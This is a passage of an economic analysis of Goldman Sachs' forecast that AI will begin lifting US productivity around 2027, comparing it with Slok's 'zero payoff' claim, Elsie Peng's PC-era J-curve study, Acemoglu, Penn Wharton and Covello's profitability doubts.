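The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, and US executives expected 2.25%. The US figure is about 0.75 points a year, half the 1.5 points Goldman estimates AI could add and far more than the 0.1 points in its 2027 forecast. But the executives are guessing, and most of them report no effect so far.

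Official statistics may also miss gains that have already happened. For many services, statisticians infer output from revenue, so a law firm that uses AI to do the same work for a lower fee may appear to produce less. Statisticians also count much of the work of reorganizing a company around AI as a cost, which lowers measured productivity at first. A larger effect is therefore hard to rule out, though these problems aren't evidence of one.

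### Slok's "zero financial payoff"

In October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, made a stronger claim than Goldman's, writing that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Lichtenberg (2026) reported the claim in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, alongside a note that Hatzius sent to clients two days after it.

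Slok divided the S&P 500 into the seven biggest technology companies and the other 493. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the seven and flat at the rest. Slok also saw no lift from AI in the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for how hard businesses use their workers and equipment.

The flat averages show that any payoff outside tech is too small to move the group as a whole, but it may not be zero. Many of the 493 companies hardly use AI, and rising costs elsewhere could hide a gain. Goldman's August study tested this more directly by separating the companies that reported productivity gains from those that didn't, but its result was inconclusive.

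Goldman's base case, as Lichtenberg reported, was that the investment would eventually raise both productivity and profits across the economy, but Hatzius didn't claim that this had happened yet. In the meantime, he expected the investment boom's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Slok doubted that ordinary companies would find it easy to turn cheap AI into revenue, arguing that "in business, intelligence is mostly judgment". Hatzius and Slok largely agree about the present, and 2026 data can't settle their disagreement about the later payoff.

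### Weaker job growth in industries that use more AI

In the same October note, Hatzius reported that AI's effect on jobs was spreading beyond tech. Outside manufacturing, employment growth is now weaker and unemployment higher in US industries where more firms use AI, and both relationships are statistically significant. In March, Walker had found only a small and insignificant correlation between AI adoption and the labor market.

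AI's effect on total employment is tiny so far. Briggs estimated on October 22 that employment in the most exposed industries had run about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, and that hiring for AI-related construction had roughly offset the shortfall.

The industries that use AI most, such as information and finance, differ from the others in many ways, including how much they hired during the pandemic and how they respond to higher interest rates. Any of those differences could slow hiring without AI, so the correlation does not show that AI has raised productivity by letting companies do the same work with fewer people.

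Even if AI did cause the weaker job growth, productivity wouldn't necessarily have risen, because it also depends on output. If an industry cuts its workforce by 5% and its output also falls by 5%, output per worker doesn't change.

Companies may also cut back on hiring before AI has made anyone more productive. In March, Walker described a "nascent reluctance to hire in anticipation of potential productivity gains". Companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had reduced job openings by 12% over the previous year, compared with 8% for all companies. Others may be cutting jobs to pay for AI. Goldman's August research found that about two-thirds of businesses were funding their AI investment from existing budgets, including money set aside for labor.

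## Has the expected date moved, and do other economists agree?

Goldman's economists set the 2027 date in October 2023, last restated it clearly in March 2025, and have not publicly changed it. In 2026 they wrote of gains "over the next decade" without naming a first year, and a study by one of them, Elsie Peng, implied that the gains might be hard to detect before about 2030. Outside economists mostly disagree with Goldman about how large the gain will be.

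### What Goldman's economists have said since October 2023

From early on, Hatzius gave one date for AI's first small effect on the US economy and a later one for most of the gain. In March 2024, he told CNN that the full effect was about five years away. Confino (2024), in *The Goldman economist who predicted the financial crash and soft landing*, reported that Hatzius expected most of the growth at the end of the 2020s or the start of the 2030s, and no effect on GDP before 2027.

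In his 2024 interview with Goldman Sachs, Briggs left the forecast unchanged because it assumed no productivity boost before 2027. He said companies were slow to adopt AI because many executives who saw its potential knew little about it, worried about privacy, or feared spending too much on an early version. He thought automating a wider set of tasks would probably require new applications built on top of the models.

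A year later, Briggs and Dong still expected the boost to begin in 2027, and they expected it to last until the late 2030s. In *Here's when AI will launch a decade-long cycle of economic growth*, Confino (2025) quoted Briggs as saying that many companies lacked the expertise or money to "restructure workflows".

The closest thing to a formal update is Abecasis's 2025 work on potential growth. Goldman Sachs reported that productivity across the whole economy had grown 1.6% a year since 2019, up from 1.2% before the pandemic. AllMind AI's *Tech, AI to speed up US productivity, GDP growth*, an automated news summary of what appears to be the same research, gives a forecast for productivity growth of 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s, with potential GDP growth of 2.1% and then 2.3%.

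That looks much like the October 2023 forecast, which had GDP growing 2% in 2027 and 2.3% in 2034. In both, productivity growth rises by about 0.1 percentage points in the late 2020s and by more in the 2030s. But AI isn't the only influence on these totals, so we can't tell from them whether the AI part stayed exactly the same.

In December 2025, Goldman Sachs' *The Global Economy Is Forecast to Post ‘Sturdy’ Growth of 2.8%* (2025) described the largest productivity benefits as "still a few years off". This agrees with the five-year timeline Hatzius gave in March 2024, which pointed to 2029, so it isn't a delay.

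Hatzius was slightly more optimistic in Goldman Sachs' *Outlook 2026* (2026), a podcast recorded that January. He put the US productivity trend at about 2%, with no significant contribution from AI yet, and said AI could raise it to 2.5%. That increase of 0.5 points is slightly larger than the 0.4 points in the baseline for 2034, but he gave no year for it and described it as a possibility rather than a forecast.

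In their outlook for 2027, published in November 2026, Hatzius's team expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to US growth in 2027, as worldwide spending rises from $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion, according to webindia123's *Global economy to grow 2.8% in 2027* (2026). This figure is six times the expected productivity boost, but it measures only spending on equipment, so it doesn't show that the boost is arriving on schedule.

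Official figures may not show the full 0.6 points either. Eastmoney's *高盛2027年经济展望* (2026), a Chinese report on the same outlook, put the contribution at only 0.2 points without semiconductors. Hatzius had explained in January that US statisticians treat chips that go into data centers as parts used up in production, so they don't count them as investment.

Goldman's economists didn't revise the path of 0.1 points in 2027 and 0.4 in 2034 in any of these statements. They have therefore kept the same date, though they have had little reason to postpone it because 2027 hasn't arrived. But they don't repeat the 0.1 figure in their 2026 statements, so outsiders can't be sure it is still in the forecast.

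### Elsie Peng's study of the PC era

In July 2026, Peng examined how long computers took to raise productivity. She used an industry panel, which follows many industries over many years, according to *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An economist can use a panel to test whether industries that invested more in computers later had faster productivity growth. A recession that hits every industry equally doesn't distort this comparison, but it also misses any gain that every industry shares equally.

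Peng found that productivity followed a J-curve after investment in information and communications technology (ICT). The investment modestly reduced productivity for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in year 12 at about 0.6 percentage points.

She gave three reasons for the delay. Semiconductors and telecom equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, until regulators intervened and competition increased in the 1990s. Many applications, especially the internet, became valuable only once enough people used them. The largest obstacle was that companies had to reorganize their work. Each dollar of ICT hardware needed at least $1.70 of intangible investment in software, data systems and new ways of working, and spending on reorganization didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. The industries that gained most were those that invested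 most in redesigning work, rather than the earliest adopters or the biggest hardware buyers.

Lichtenberg writes that if ChatGPT's release in 2022 is the equivalent of the PC's in 1981, significant gains would arrive around 2030 and peak around 2034. He doesn't attribute the 2030 and 2034 dates to Peng. According to the article, Goldman's official view was still that AI will "meaningfully boost productivity growth over the next decade".

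The table applies the PC-era delays to AI and compares the result with Goldman's baseline. The baseline figure for 2030 assumes a straight line between the published figures for 2027 and 2034.

| Stage in the PC era | Years from the start | Same delay after 2022 | AI boost in Goldman's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drag ends | 4 | 2026 | None |
| Gains become significant | 8 | 2030 | About 0.2 points |
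| Gains peak at about 0.6 points | 12 | 2034 | 0.4 points |
| Boom appears in national data | 15 | 2037 | – |

On this reading, Peng's results and the baseline are compatible, because both have small or undetectable effects in the late 2020s and much larger ones by 2034. The year 2027 would be year five, when the drag from computers had ended but economists could not yet distinguish the gains from zero. A boost of 0.1 points would be just as hard to detect.

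The exact years are less reliable than the general pattern. Twelve years after 1981 is 1993, but national productivity growth stayed flat until the late 1990s. Peng's count may start when each industry began investing heavily, which for many would be later than 1981, or the early gains may have been too small to show up in the national figures. If the count should start with heavy investment, 2022 is probably a year or so too early a starting point for AI as well.

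### Spending that the statistics miss

Intangible investment helps explain why productivity falls first in a J-curve. Suppose a company has 100 employees and ten of them spend a year redesigning how everyone works. The company pays for the same number of hours but sells 10% less, so its measured productivity falls 10%. If statisticians counted the new design as an investment, as they would a machine, they would record little or no fall. Once the new design starts to work, the company produces more with no recorded investment to explain the increase, and measured productivity rises sharply.

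Goldman's economists applied this to AI in a May 2026 note. They argued that spending on software and reorganization was growing alongside the hardware boom, and that companies usually record it purely as a cost, which masks productivity gains. Semafor called this spending "equivalent" to hardware spending, which it put at $400 billion in 2025 and probably $700 billion in 2026.

The amount of AI-related intangible spending is uncertain, but Lichtenberg cites an Atlanta Fed survey that implies about $280 billion in 2026. That is 40 cents for each dollar of hardware, if Semafor's $700 billion is the right figure for hardware spending. At the PC-era ratio of $1.70, companies would be spending about $1.2 trillion. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it measures one early year of AI against the whole PC era, when reorganization came late. But Peng also found that companies were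 investing in reorganization more slowly than they did in the 1990s.

Even $280 billion, about 0.9% of US GDP, could matter for the 2027 forecast. If it grew from nothing over four years and statisticians missed all of it, they would have understated growth by around 0.2 points a year. The true error should be smaller, since they already count some software as investment, but even half that error would match the 0.1 points Goldman expects in 2027.

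### Will AI be faster or slower than the PC?

People have taken up generative AI much faster than they did the PC or the internet. In Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026), Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, cites a Stanford estimate that it reached about 53% adoption within three years. According to Peng, investment in AI hardware is also rising faster than ICT investment did.

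Two of the old delays should be shorter this time. Companies already have computers and internet connections, and an employee can get some use from a chatbot even if nobody else in the company has one. AI may also make part of its own adoption cheaper, because software is one of the intangibles companies need, and software development is one of the two areas where they most often report gains of around 30%.

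Other delays could be as long or longer. Chips are a major expense again. Covello says semiconductor makers are earning record profits while most other companies in the AI supply chain have yet to profit from AI. Some workers are also resisting the technology. In an April 2026 survey of 2,400 knowledge workers by the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 29% admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. Both firms have a commercial interest in AI adoption, as Lichtenberg points out, so the number may not be reliable.

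Pressure to use AI can also raise adoption figures without much benefit. Semafor cited a Financial Times report that Amazon staff were giving the company's AI agent unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores.

AI's advantages over the PC mostly concern how quickly people get access to it, while the main obstacle in Peng's study was reorganizing work. Most of the consumers in the 53% also use free versions, which is weak evidence of how companies operate. AI could well take less time than the PC's eight years, but fast adoption alone isn't good evidence that it will.

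### Acemoglu and Penn Wharton expect smaller gains

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known case for a small effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that about 20% of US work tasks were exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that share by average cost savings of about 14%, he calculated that total factor productivity would rise by no more than 0.66% over the decade. He expected GDP to rise by roughly 1% over the same period, or about 0.1 percentage points a year.

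Goldman's economists replied that Acemoglu assumed too few automated tasks and left out most of the gains from workers moving to other useful work. Putting Goldman's estimate of 25% of tasks into Acemoglu's formula raises the gain in total factor productivity from 0.66% to about 3.6%, still far below the 15% gain in output per hour that Goldman expects from wide adoption. Most of the remaining gap depends on what people do with the time AI saves, though part of it arises because total factor productivity is a narrower measure than output per hour.

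The dispute is mainly about the size of the gain, but timing also matters. Acemoglu counted only the tasks that companies could profitably automate within ten years, while Goldman's 25% has no time limit. He took the 23% from a study of computer vision, and AI has become much more capable since 2024, so his figure is probably too low now. His doubts about whether saved time becomes new output are harder to dismiss.

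In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group that estimates the economic effects of policy, published *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. It projected that AI would raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, almost 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. It expected the boost to annual growth to peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fade as adoption levels off, leaving a permanent boost of less than 0.04 points.

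| Estimate | Total gain | Largest yearly boost |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 1% of GDP over ten years | About 0.1 points on average |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% by 2035 | 0.2 points, in 2032 |
| Goldman's baseline | About 2% by 2034 | 0.4 points, in 2034 |
| Goldman, with wide adoption | About 15% over ten years | 1.5 points on average, undated |

Goldman's baseline is much closer to its critics' estimates than to its own estimate of what AI could do if widely adopted. The baseline is about twice Acemoglu's figure, while the wide-adoption estimate is about 15 times that figure. Penn Wharton and Goldman roughly agree that AI's effect will build into the early 2030s, but they disagree about its size and later path. Penn Wharton expects the boost to shrink after 2032, while Goldman expects it to still be rising in 2034. Data from 2027 is unlikely to settle these disagreements.

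### Covello's doubts are about profit

Covello works at Goldman but outside Hatzius's economics team, and he asks whether the companies paying for AI will earn their money back. In May 2026 he wrote that most businesses had yet to see any return on their AI spending, citing an MIT study and other reports. The companies that build AI models and the largest data center operators were using up cash and borrowing more. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (June 2026), he called the economics of AI more questionable than two years earlier.

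The economists had been more comfortable with the spending. eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says* reported their estimate that AI could be worth $20 trillion to the US if widely adopted, $8 trillion of which would go to companies as income from capital. Both views can be right, because customers may get much of the gain and the $8 trillion might go to firms other than those that built the data centers.

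Covello and Peng also see a similar obstacle. Covello thinks companies first need to organize their data and learn to send each task to a suitable model, using cheap ones for simple work. He doesn't think the models' abilities are holding companies back. Much of the work he describes is the intangible investment Peng found to be lagging. He advised executives to "Slow down now so you can speed up later", which would delay the gains if many of them did so.

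One of the economists' reassurances has also weakened. They had argued, eWeek reported, that US AI investment was modest by historical standards, at less than 1% of GDP compared with 2% to 5% in the railroad, electrification and dot-com booms. In its outlook for 2027, according to Eastmoney, the team expects AI-related spending to reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of that year, or nearly 4% of the US economy. That would put AI investment well within the range of those earlier booms, while the baseline productivity boost would still be 0.1 points.
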